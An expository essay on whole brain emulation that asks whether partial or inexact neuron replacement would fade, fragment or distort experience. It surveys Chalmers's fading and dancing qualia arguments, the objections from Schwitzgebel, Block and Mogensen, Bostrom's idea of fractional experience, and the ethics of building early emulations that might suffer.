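# Altered consciousness in brain emulation: whether partial replacement distorts experience, and the ethics of taking the risk

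## What brain emulation is and how it might alter experience

Whole brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain in a computer. Engineers would record the brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model from the record, and run the model so that it works as the original did. A related proposal is to replace small pieces of a living brain with artificial ones until little or no tissue remains. Nobody has done either to a human, and work on animals has so far produced incomplete models, mostly of small nervous systems.

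One of these methods might only partly work, leaving a patient or model that talks, remembers and answers questions even though some of the artificial parts are crude or wrong. It is an open question whether such a mind would have ordinary experience, reduced or distorted experience, or none. The answer affects whether it is permissible to build the early versions, which are the most likely to have these flaws.

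### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the term to brains and distinguished it from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causal workings that produce them, at some suitable level of description.

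They define the difference between simulation and emulation mathematically. A system's state $x(t)$ changes by a rule $f$ under inputs $I$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and its output is $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system, with rule $F$ and output function $G$, simulates the first if the same inputs, from nearly the same starting state, give the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if $F$ and $f$ are the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. An emulation's outputs therefore match because its internal dynamics match, without anyone having to tune $G$.

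An emulation probably can't match a brain exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the emulation and the original can grow until the two diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave in a way that the original might have.

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, but the diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

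How an emulation might alter experience depends heavily on its level of detail. An emulation at the level of spiking neurons reproduces which cells fire and when, but leaves out most of the chemistry inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some level, finer detail makes no functional difference to what happens above it, and they concede that whole brain emulation is not feasible if no such level exists. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, the consensus on the level needed lay somewhere between spiking networks and models that also track concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Two participants thought that protein complexes might matter, at least at first.

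A model can also meet the definition of an emulation and still be a poor likeness. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requirements include a complete and accurate wiring diagram, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond to signals). They treat faithfulness, or how well the model's predictions match biological measurements, as a separate quantity. Faithfulness is always relative to a stated set of measures, and nobody knows how to measure experience directly. Their threshold for a "whole" brain emulation is also only 90 percent of the brain's neurons.

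### Two routes, and who bears the risk

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a form of gradual replacement called nanotransfer. A tiny device attaches to a single neuron and learns to reproduce its behaviour and connections. Once it does this well enough, it replaces the neuron, perhaps sending the processing to an outside computer by radio, and the procedure moves on to the next neuron. The stage in between, when the brain is part tissue and part artefact, can be called partial substitution.

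Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that gradual replacement will come first. The equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain and connect with it seamlessly, at scales below a thousandth of a millimetre, while it kept working. The same equipment could also be used to take a brain apart and scan the pieces.

Scanning a dead brain is closer to what laboratories already do with animal tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, people correct its mistakes, and modellers then estimate how strongly each connection acts and how each cell responds. This procedure destroys the brain, and a harmless scan of a living one seems a long way off. Water movement in tissue limits magnetic resonance imaging to details about 7.7 micrometres across, more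 than a thousand times coarser than the 5-nanometre resolution on which Sandberg and Bostrom base their plan.

Gradual replacement and destructive scanning put different beings at risk. Gradual replacement endangers a patient who already has a life and who would live through every intermediate stage and every faulty part. With destructive scanning, the original person risks everything on the result. Chalmers remarks that if the emulation has no experience, then arguably the person no longer exists. Whether a conscious emulation would be the same person or a new one is a separate question, and the question of what it experiences arises either way.

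The emulation itself could be a victim. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that no emulation can accept or refuse its own creation. Chomanski also quotes Anders Sandberg on how exposed it would be, since anyone with access to the computer could erase it, change its mental states or copy it without its knowledge.

Researchers will probably emulate animals before people. According to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, Sandberg expects the earliest attempts to use pond snails and fruit flies, followed by mice. This work endangers the living animals that laboratories use, and may also endanger the emulated animals, whose moral status Sandberg (2014) describes as uncertain in *Ethics of brain emulations*.

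### The vocabulary of experience

A being is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that being, for example when it sees red, hears a voice or has a toothache. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and the plainer word is "experience". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a tooth.

Chalmers uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson to show why the topic is hard. Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room, knows all about the physical processes behind colour vision, but not what it is like to see red. If that is right, a complete physical description of an emulation could leave open what the emulation experiences, or whether it experiences anything. No instrument can settle the matter, so researchers have to rely on introspective reports, meaning what subjects say, or are disposed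 to say, about their own experience.

Experiences also have valence, meaning that they are more or less pleasant or unpleasant. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) uses "sentience" for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and argues that it matters morally because suffering is contrary to the interests of whoever suffers. A being whose interests count for its own sake is a moral patient. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a conscious system can suffer only if it also has a model of itself, states with negative valence, and "transparency", which means roughly that it cannot recognise those states as mere representations and so takes them as real. On this account, a damaged emulation could be conscious yet unable to suffer if the damage removed one of the three.

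The main dispute over which systems can be conscious is between functionalists and biological theorists. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on functional organisation, the pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs. On this view, silicon with the right organisation would do as well as neurons. Biological theorists hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no computer could have it. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, partly because nobody can explain how neurons give rise to experience either, and there is no known reason in principle why only neurons could.

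Some positions fall in between. Chomanski reports an objection from Eric Mandelbaum, who suggests that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, an emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than most proponents suppose. *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap on preserving and perhaps reviving people, describes a related view that the machine's components must physically interact as the brain's do. That might rule out ordinary computers and require neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate the layout of nervous tissue.

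Functionalists use the term functional isomorph for a system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a brain, whatever its material. Their principle of organisational invariance is that functional isomorphs have the same experience. Simulation preserves some properties but not others. A simulated computer is a computer, but a simulated rainstorm, in Chalmers's example, is not wet. Functionalists think experience is like computing in this respect, and biological theorists think it is more like wetness.

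### Five outcomes

Whether a subject could notice a change in its own experience depends on how exact the replacement is. Noticing a change means forming a judgement about it, which is something the brain does. If the artificial parts send exactly the signals that the old tissue would have sent, the rest of the brain receives the same input, and the subject says the same things as before even if its experience has changed. A respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, similarly observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would go on expressing enthusiasm simply because it is faithful. If the parts are inexact, the subject may report a real change, but it may also complain of a change that never happened.

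The first possibility is that experience continues unchanged, and the subject is right to notice and report no difference. Chalmers defends this outcome for exact functional copies, using a thought experiment in which neurons are replaced one at a time.

Or there might be no experience at all, as biological theorists predict for a full emulation, in which case no one would be left to notice the loss. The system may still report, falsely but without meaning to deceive, that it is conscious, because it has inherited the speech habits of a person who was.

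Experience might instead weaken throughout, with paler colours, fainter sounds, and duller pains and pleasures, while every kind of experience remains. This is usually called fading qualia, provided the subject's behaviour and reports stay the same. Chalmers thinks it plausible that such a subject would not even believe that anything had changed. A cruder replacement might disturb judgement as well as weaken experience, and the patient might well complain that the world had gone flat.

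Experience might instead lose some components while the rest stay the same, which is called partial consciousness. Chalmers mentions a subject who loses visual but not auditory experience, and another whose colour experience is reduced to black and white. He counts these cases as fading too, but losing sight is different from having all experience dim, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the other. People who go blind in the ordinary way can generally tell, because they lose visual information as well as visual experience. If an artificial visual area passed on the right information without the experience, the person would still report seeing.

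Finally, experience might be present but different. Özkural (2014), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, thinks a brain simulation would probably have experience, which might differ significantly from a human being's. Some differences would be harmless, such as red things looking the way green things used to. Others would change valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is, and in the worst case the mind would be in constant pain or dread. An emulation whose pain has its normal effects will say that it hurts if it has a working voice and somebody is listening. But a fault could cut the path from pain to speech, and an emulated mouse cannot speak at all. The subject also cannot always compare its state with how things used to feel, because its memories may have passed through the same faulty process.

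These outcomes can occur together. For example, an emulation could lack sight, hear normally and be in distress. The moral stakes also differ, since an emulation without experience cannot suffer, while a distressed one may suffer for as long as it runs.

### Early systems and inexact copies

Chalmers's hopeful conclusion about partial substitution applies only if the new elements are functional duplicates of the old ones. Early systems are unlikely to meet this condition. Electron microscopes show the wiring but reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a connection acts. Recordings of live activity could fill some of the gap, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-spike precision. Passive recordings are also often consistent with more than one set of model parameters. Modellers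 still largely omit neuromodulation, and nobody knows which omissions matter.

So developers would have to build emulations to find out. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cycle in which modellers run the model, compare its activity with recordings they held back and its behaviour with the animal's, trace the discrepancies to missing data or bad assumptions, and try again. Sandberg, in a passage Chomanski quotes, goes further and presents emulation as a programme for testing the assumptions it rests on, including functionalism.

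This is a sensible way to improve a model, but the cycle corrects only activity and behaviour. A fault that distorted experience but left both within tolerance would survive every round. Other faults would show up only after somebody had run the system, and if the system could feel anything, it would already have felt their effects. Chomanski describes the resulting worry, shared by several philosophers, that engineering errors could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and that researchers who cannot tell what a system experiences would not know there was anything to stop.

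The technical literature mostly does not address the problem. Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation", a model with the same kind of qualia as the original brain, among their success criteria, but they set it aside because they consider it poorly understood and hard to operationalize. Zanichelli and colleagues say in their preface that they do not examine the ethics of brain emulation or questions about consciousness.

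## The argument from replacing neurons one at a time

Nobody can yet build a partly artificial brain and ask its owner what has changed, so philosophers use thought experiments. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle imagines surgeons replacing a patient's brain tissue with silicon chips, a little at a time, and describes several possible outcomes. In one, the patient's mental life continues as before. In another, the patient stays conscious but gradually loses control of the body and ends up paralysed.

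In the outcome that matters most here, the patient's experience shrinks while their behaviour stays normal. Doctors hold up a red object and ask the patient what it is. The patient sees nothing and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly answer, "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually the patient's experience disappears, and the doctors notice no difference.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that nothing in such a brain could produce the panic. The chips send the remaining neurons the same signals they would have received anyway, so those neurons behave exactly as they would in a patient calmly looking at a red object. They have no extra activity that could form the belief "I can't see anything", and Searle would hardly want to say that the silicon forms it. A hidden panic would require a mind that operates independently of everything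 happening in the brain.

This seems right as long as the chips are exact. But the reply rules out only the patient's being aware of the loss. Experience might still shrink without the patient believing that it had, and Chalmers needs a separate argument to rule that out.

### Fading qualia

The argument defends organisational invariance, the principle that functional isomorphs (systems with the same functional organisation) have the same experience. Their organisation must match in enough detail to determine their behavioural dispositions, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain. Isomorphs must also be in matching states at the time, or a person who is awake might count as an isomorph of their sleeping twin.

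He assumes the opposite of what he wants to prove and tries to derive something hard to believe:

1. Robot, a silicon isomorph of a conscious man called Dave, has no experience.
2. A series of beings connects Dave to Robot. Each has slightly more silicon and slightly less tissue than the one before, and all are isomorphs of Dave.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades out.
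4. It does not disappear suddenly.
5. If it fades, then a being in the middle, called Joe, is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. Conscious, rational beings whose minds are working properly are not that wrong about their own experience.
7. So the assumption in step 1 is false, and Robot has experience.

The name Dave comes from Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*; Chalmers uses himself.

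For step 2, each chip needs tiny devices that convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and convert the results back. Once two neighbouring neurons have both been replaced, their chips can communicate directly, so biochemical signalling remains only at the edges of the silicon region. If glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal support cells) turn out to matter, the surgeons replace those too. Some critics doubt that silicon could ever do a neuron's job. Chalmers answers that if they are right, silicon isomorphs are impossible and the principle does not apply to silicon.

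Step 4 excludes a sudden loss of experience. Suppose Dave has a throbbing headache at a basketball game, where the crowd is shouting and the uniforms are bright red and yellow. If replacing a single neuron could end his experience, a surgeon could switch all of it off and on by swapping that neuron for a chip and back again. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because in every known fundamental law one magnitude depends continuously on another, and because any switching point would be arbitrary.

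Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez challenged this step in 2024 with a mathematical model, which Mogensen describes. Let $H$ be the vividness of experience and let $L$ track the number of active neurons, on a scale that allows negative values. Vividness changes over time according to

$$\dot H = LH + H^3 - H^5.$$

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the levels at which $H$ can settle. While $L$ is above $-1/4$, $H$ can hold steady at a value above about 0.71. Once $L$ drops below $-1/4$, the only level left is zero. At that threshold, a tiny loss of neurons would take a fairly vivid experience to nothing. The model shows how a loss could be abrupt, but Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that even in the model $H$ passes through every value in between on its way down.

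If experience fades instead, Joe is the problem. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe may see a tepid pink. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and his headache is only a twinge. Yet as Dave's isomorph he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise, and if judgements are functional states, he sincerely judges that it is all as intense as he says. (Pink may be a poor illustration. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that a pink experience is a different experience from a red one, and not obviously less of an experience.)

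The argument therefore rests on step 6. Chalmers supports it with ordinary cases of fading. People who are dozing off have less experience, and they function differently and do not believe they are wide awake. A dog's colour experience is poorer than a human's, and so is its ability to tell colours apart. Joe would differ from these cases because he can still tell every shade apart. Chalmers grants that some patients sincerely deny being blind, but he says their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, whereas Joe's work as well as Dave's.

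Chalmers argues only that the laws of nature probably do not allow a being like Joe, and he accepts that one could be described without contradiction. If he is right, the same reasoning applies to any isomorph that a series of small steps can reach, including a crowd of people who each do the job of one neuron and communicate by radio.

### Dancing qualia

The fading qualia argument doesn't rule out that silicon supports a different kind of experience. If Robot sees blue where Dave sees red, the beings in between might see intermediate colours, and they would not be badly wrong about anything, because their experiences could be as vivid and finely differentiated as they claim. Chalmers therefore adds another thought experiment.

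Suppose surgeons replace the brain a tenth at a time. Red and blue are too different to be linked by ten unnoticeable steps, so the experiences at some two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably, although at most a tenth of the brain differs between them. The surgeons build a silicon version of that tenth and install it as a backup in the person's head, with a switch that determines whether the tissue or the silicon drives the rest of the brain.

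The person looks at an apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. By assumption, the person's experience of the apple changes from red to blue and back. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals in either position, so the person shows no surprise and does not even lose track of a conversation. Chalmers thinks this is even less believable than Joe's case, since the change is large and sudden and the person is paying full attention. He adds that if a change of material alone could alter experience, our own qualia might be dancing right now, because the molecules in a brain change all the time while its functions stay the same.

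He admits that the switch can't directly compare isomorphs that run at very different speeds or have different histories. It also can't rule out differences too slight to notice, such as between two dark reds, or changes at the edge of vision, where the person isn't paying attention. He considers these possibilities coherent but arbitrary. If the switch controlled a part as large as half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice any change.

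In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia the stronger argument. According to Mogensen, he has since changed his mind and prefers fading qualia.

### Noticing a change

In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) object that Chalmers wrongly equates a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the patient CarboBob when the original visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one, so the experience has changed. But to experience the change, SiliBob would have to compare the blue apple with a memory of the red one.

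Van Heuveln and colleagues think this memory would not be available. On Chalmers's own view, experiences go along with physical states, so the brain cannot store an old experience and retrieve it later. More plausibly, remembering how something looked reactivates some of the machinery involved in seeing it. In SiliBob that machinery is now silicon, so he remembers the apple as blue, and as far as he can tell its color never changed.

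They add a version in which the switch replaces the whole brain and destroys the old one. SiliBob would then be physically the same whether or not CarboBob had ever existed, so nothing in him could register that CarboBob saw red.

Chalmers replied on his website that the objection works only if flipping the switch brings in a different subject. This is why he limited the replaced part to a tenth of the brain, and he would accept 5 percent or less. Replacing a bit of someone's visual cortex is unlikely to turn them into someone else, so the same person's experience would change without their noticing, which he finds absurd.

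The reply deals with the whole-brain version and any suggestion that there are two people in the story, but not with the point about memory, which applies equally well to a single subject. If Bob's memory of red depends on the part that was switched, his failure to notice the change has a mundane explanation, which makes it less absurd. But if recalling a colour relies partly on tissue outside the switched region, Bob might remember red while seeing blue and still say nothing, and the case would be as strange as Chalmers says.

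### Whether to believe Joe

The philosopher Ned Block attacks step 6 in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) by disputing Chalmers's claim that Joe has no functional pathology. As Mogensen reports the argument, Joe's introspective processes go completely wrong, which is naturally read as a pathology. Chalmers had said that Joe's processes must be working as well as Dave's because the two are isomorphs. Block answers that this begs the question by assuming that functional organisation settles whether a mind is healthy.

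Block seems to be right about the logic. Introspection is meant to find out what one is experiencing, so a process that always gets this wrong fails even if every part responds correctly to its inputs. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs a firmer basis for the premise but suspects that someone will find one, since something bizarre is clearly going on in Joe's case.

In Schwitzgebel's view, the argument is meant to persuade people who are unsure whether Robot has experience. Robot says that it does, in the same words Dave would use, so these people must already think that a system with no experience could make such reports. Yet to accept step 6 they have to trust Joe, who says the same things and may be built largely of the same parts as Robot. They could extend their trust in Dave along the series towards Robot, or their distrust of Robot back towards Dave. Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the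 set-up that favours one over the other.

Believing that introspection never fails doesn't help either, because the doubter can then ask whether Joe is really introspecting or only going through a process that looks like introspection from outside, as Robot may be.

Chalmers has a partial answer, although he wrote it before this objection was made. His premise is about conscious beings, so Robot is not a counterexample if it lacks experience, because, in his words, "there is nobody in there to be wrong." Joe differs from Robot in being conscious by assumption. But everyone whose introspection has seemed reliable so far has had a brain made entirely of tissue. That is weak evidence that introspection would be reliable in a being whose visual cortex is silicon, particularly if one is unsure whether silicon supports experience.

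Schwitzgebel also uses a deliberately crude model of the brain to explain how Joe could go wrong. Suppose an introspection module, still made of neurons, queries the visual area to check for a red experience. The visual area is now silicon and, as the thought experiment requires, sends back exactly the signal that the old tissue would have sent. The module produces the judgment that there is a vivid red experience, whether or not there is one. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green, so that even a person with excellent eyesight will call the tree green.

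Real introspection is surely messier, but the point does not depend on the module. It applies to any report from a partly replaced brain. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that experience has faded and $R$ the patient's report that everything is as vivid as before. With exact parts, the patient gives the same report either way, so $P(R \mid F) = P(R \mid \neg F)$, and by Bayes's theorem

$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(\neg F \mid R)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)}.$$

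The subject's report shouldn't change anyone's opinion if people on both sides can predict it in advance. Chalmers imagines having the backup circuit installed in his own head and says there would be no point, since he already knows he would report a constant red. Yet he also says his report would be evidence that is hard to dispute seriously.

Schwitzgebel developed this objection partly from earlier work with David Billy Udell on Susan Schneider's chip test, which would test whether a material supports consciousness by putting it into someone's brain. Schwitzgebel does not reject Chalmers's conclusion, and has defended a similar one on other grounds. He argues that there are probably many behaviourally sophisticated alien species, made in very different ways, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were among the few with the right material for consciousness.

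### Between fading and sudden loss

Mogensen grants Chalmers the premise about introspection but proposes an alternative to the two options in step 3. On this proposal, it is indeterminate whether Joe has all of Dave's experience or none of it, but he does not have faded experience.

The idea suits a biological theorist who thinks that an experience is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is to H₂O. In the series from Dave to Robot, the pattern stays the same and only the material changes, so it becomes less and less clear whether to call it a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue there, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else or a faint bronze of Aristotle.

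Mogensen labels the series $X_1$ to $X_n$, where $X_1$ is Dave and $X_n$ is Robot. To illustrate with invented numbers, let $n$ be 101, and replace 1 percent of the neurons at each step. Suppose that a system counts as a brain only if enough of it is neural tissue, and that our use of the word "brain" allows the minimum to be any whole percentage from 31 to 70. That makes 40 acceptable cut-offs. Under supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it holds on every acceptable cut-off, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. The share of cut-offs on which it holds can serve as its degree of truth.

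| Being | Neural tissue left | Cut-offs met | "It has Dave's experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (Dave) | 100% | 40 of 40 | True |
| $X_{31}$ | 70% | 40 of 40 | True |
| $X_{32}$ | 69% | 39 of 40 | Indeterminate, degree 0.975 |
| $X_{51}$ (Joe) | 50% | 20 of 40 | Indeterminate, degree 0.5 |
| $X_{70}$ | 31% | 1 of 40 | Indeterminate, degree 0.025 |
| $X_{71}$ | 30% | 0 of 40 | False |
| $X_{101}$ (Robot) | 0% | 0 of 40 | False |

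On 20 of the cut-offs, Joe has Dave's full experience and describes it correctly. On the other 20 he has no experience, so there is no conscious subject to be mistaken. He doesn't mistake a pale pink experience for a bright red one on any of the cut-offs, so the case doesn't contradict the premise about introspection.

No neighbouring pair marks a sudden loss either. The statement "$X_{50}$ has Dave's experience and $X_{51}$ does not" holds only if the cut-off is exactly 51 percent, so it isn't true, and the same goes for every other pair. Awkwardly, the statement that some pair marks the boundary is still true, because every cut-off puts the boundary somewhere, even though it isn't true of any particular pair that it marks the boundary.

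Philosophers called epistemicists think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so they would have to accept that experience vanishes at a particular neuron. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If you write a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the pencil leaves no mark. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience might degrade while the experience goes on presenting the same vivid scene, until the experience stops. Joe would have nothing to notice, because people mostly attend to what their experience presents and can hardly attend to the experience itself.

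Chalmers, like Searle, has the intuition that consciousness can't be vague, so there is always a definite answer to whether a being is conscious. Mogensen replies that evolution led from single cells to humans by small steps, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. The term "brain activity" is also obviously vague, so insisting that consciousness is sharp comes close to assuming that the biological theory is false, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

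The proposal also has to work for any order of replacement. If the surgeons start by replacing all the neurons that encode visual information and no others, a biological theorist might expect Joe to lose his visual experience and keep the rest, which would be partial consciousness. Joe would then be conscious and blind while insisting that he could see, and Chalmers's argument would apply again.

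Mogensen avoids this by adopting neural holism, the view that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern. On this view, the surviving neurons for hearing and touch do not produce experience independently of the rest. Joe has all of Dave's experience, including sight, if the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, and none if it doesn't. People blinded by damage to the visual cortex differ from Joe because their brain-wide pattern contains no visual information, whereas his contains visual information supplied by the chips.

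Neural holism is controversial, but Chalmers is badly placed to reject it. Mogensen notes that Chalmers accepts, with some caveats, the related view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because the whole is. A main reason for rejecting holism comes from theories on which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity might not be available for report, so people could have experiences they can't accurately describe even when nothing is wrong with them. This possibility undermines step 6. Mogensen concedes that there may be other grounds for rejecting holism.

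Mogensen's view also has an implication that biological theorists may find hard to accept. If Joe's brain is still mostly tissue, he sees normally with a visual cortex made entirely of silicon, even though a theorist may think that silicon contributes nothing to experience. The view would be good news for a patient with a small and perfect implant. But halfway through replacement, there might be no fact about whether the patient was conscious, and then no test could find out. Nick Bostrom has proposed another alternative to fading, in which Joe's experience has the same quality as Dave's but there is less of it.

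So the argument is weaker than Chalmers thought, but anyone who denies that isomorphs have experiences must still accept unnoticed errors about experience on a huge scale, a sudden loss of experience, or borderline consciousness together with holism. None of these is absurd, and Schwitzgebel's explanation makes the errors seem almost routine.

### Replacements that are not exact

Even if every objection failed, the argument would cover only exact functional isomorphs, which early systems are unlikely to be. Chalmers sets aside Searle's paralysed patient because chips that leave someone paralysed have not preserved the brain's organisation. Mogensen adds that the principle could be true even if only living tissue could ever be an isomorph of a human brain.

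A replacement part can fail to be a functional duplicate without giving any outward sign. Mark Bishop, a critic of machine consciousness, considered a series that ends in a wind-up system, which runs through one fixed sequence of states regardless of its inputs. Chalmers replied that this process would probably destroy beliefs and other cognitive states, so the fading qualia argument, which relies on preserving them, does not apply. Functional duplication depends on how a system would respond to other inputs, including ones it never receives. An artificial region that passes every clinical test, in a patient who seems well, would still not be a functional duplicate if it would respond wrongly to a situation nobody tested.

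Chalmers's appeal to continuity in the laws of nature gives some support to the idea that a nearly exact copy of a brain would have nearly the same experience. But continuity doesn't limit how steeply experience changes as the copy becomes less exact, and Chalmers accepts that a small change in one quantity can produce a large change in another. An error that looks small in a record of neural firing might therefore make a large difference to how much something hurts.

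Faulty parts also remove the protection step 6 was supposed to provide. Chalmers says that when people's belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, "anything goes", and they may believe that they are Napoleon. He is explaining why patients who deny their blindness don't threaten his argument, but the point also applies to a patient whose implant has damaged their judgement. Such a patient might have lost most of their experience and insist that all was well, or be in severe pain and unable to recognise that something was wrong. Searle's paralysed patient is also possible, even if organisational invariance is true, because the chips could spare the parts of the brain that support pain and disable the ones that control speech and movement, leaving the patient unable to ask the surgeons to stop.

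## Arguments that a partial brain has less experience or only part of it

In the fading qualia argument, Chalmers assumes that experience must become dimmer or poorer if it does not vanish suddenly. Nick Bostrom thinks there could instead be less of an experience while its quality stays the same, much as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical headaches. Jacques Mallah thinks that a brain with missing parts would lose some components of its experience and keep the rest.

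### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, begins by arguing that two brains in identical states have two experiences that feel the same, not one shared experience. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. And if the universe is also infinite, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could ever cause any pain.

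Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two, assuming for simplicity that a computer running the right program would be conscious. In his example, engineers split every wire and gate of such a computer lengthwise with a sheet of insulation, and the two halves go on running the same program in step. The insulation changes only what would happen if one half were blocked, since current could no longer get round the blockage by crossing into the other half. He concludes that the insulation creates the second experience.

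The engineers could also add the insulation gradually. If they insulate one component at a time, the first few make no difference, because a single gate is too simple to support experience. Once a large enough section runs in duplicate for long enough, it produces a second copy of part of the experience. If they instead put a leaky insulator everywhere at once and slowly improve it, no part of the experience separates before the rest. Bostrom suggests there might then be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78.

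The number could also be less than one. An AND gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that each gate in a computer does this only with probability $p$, because its behaviour is inherently random. Bostrom's argument then runs as follows:

1. At $p = 1$, the computer runs the program and has the experience.
2. At $p = 0.5$, the outputs have nothing to do with the inputs, so the computer isn't running the program.
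3. At any value in between, the computer will occasionally be lucky, and every gate will give the right output. Consider only these lucky runs, which all go through the same sequence of states.
4. It is implausible that the whole experience vanishes at some exact value of $p$.
5. The experience can't disappear part by part either, because all the gates are equally unreliable.
6. So the quantity of experience falls smoothly as $p$ falls, and its quality stays the same.

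Bostrom gives no formula for the quantity. One simple candidate is how much the inputs change the probability that a gate outputs 1. An AND gate outputs 1 with probability $p$ when it should and $1-p$ when it shouldn't, so the difference is $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$. The table applies this measure to a toy program of 1,000 gate operations.

| Chance that each gate is right | Quantity of experience, if it equals $2p-1$ | Chance of a perfect run |
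|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.925 | 0.85 | About $10^{-34}$ |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | About $10^{-125}$ |
| 0.5 | 0 | About $10^{-301}$ |

On this measure, a lucky run at $p = 0.75$ contains half an experience. The experience isn't half as intense, half as long or missing half its contents. Bostrom says half an experience is less than one in the same sense that one is less than two. The subject can't notice the difference and would describe the experience in the same words in every row.

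Step 6 is the least secure. Bostrom rules out a sudden loss and a loss in fragments, but a critic could still say that the experience gets dimmer. A computationalist can answer that the computer is either running this program or not, and that no other program is available to produce a dimmer experience. Bostrom also mentions that it might be indeterminate whether the computer is running the program. He thinks we could then use fractions to describe such cases more precisely.

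The result also depends on how the gates fail. A gate that normally works perfectly, but has a 2 percent chance of a fault that sets its output by coin toss, is also right 99 percent of the time, but Bostrom treats it differently. He holds that the computer has run the program in full if no fault occurs during the run, but that faulty gates only mimic the program when their coin tosses happen to give the right outputs. Ordinary hardware with occasional faults seems closer to this case, so unreliable chips would not automatically produce fractional experiences.

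### Whether the fractions help against Chalmers

Bostrom applies the idea to Joe, the half-silicon man in Chalmers's argument. If Joe has a smaller quantity of the same vivid experience as Dave, he is right to call it vivid, so he doesn't make the absurd error that Chalmers's argument relies on.

Mogensen replies that we also need to know what happens at the end of the series. If every replacement preserves the quality of the experience and reduces its quantity, Robot still has some of the experience and is therefore conscious. If the last replacement removes what is left, a vivid experience disappears suddenly, and Bostrom doesn't dispute Chalmers's claim that this is implausible.

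The second part of this reply may not hold. If the quantity of experience falls in proportion to the remaining tissue, the last step removes vivid experience but only a tiny amount of it, so no magnitude changes abruptly.

A bigger problem is that Bostrom derives fractional quantities of experience from the assumption that the right computation produces experience. On that assumption Robot is conscious, and if its chips are as reliable as neurons, there is no reason to expect the quantity to fall. A biological theorist could borrow the idea of fractional experience, but would need a separate argument that losing tissue reduces the quantity. Bostrom claims only to have weakened one argument for organisational invariance, and he thinks the principle might well be true for other reasons.

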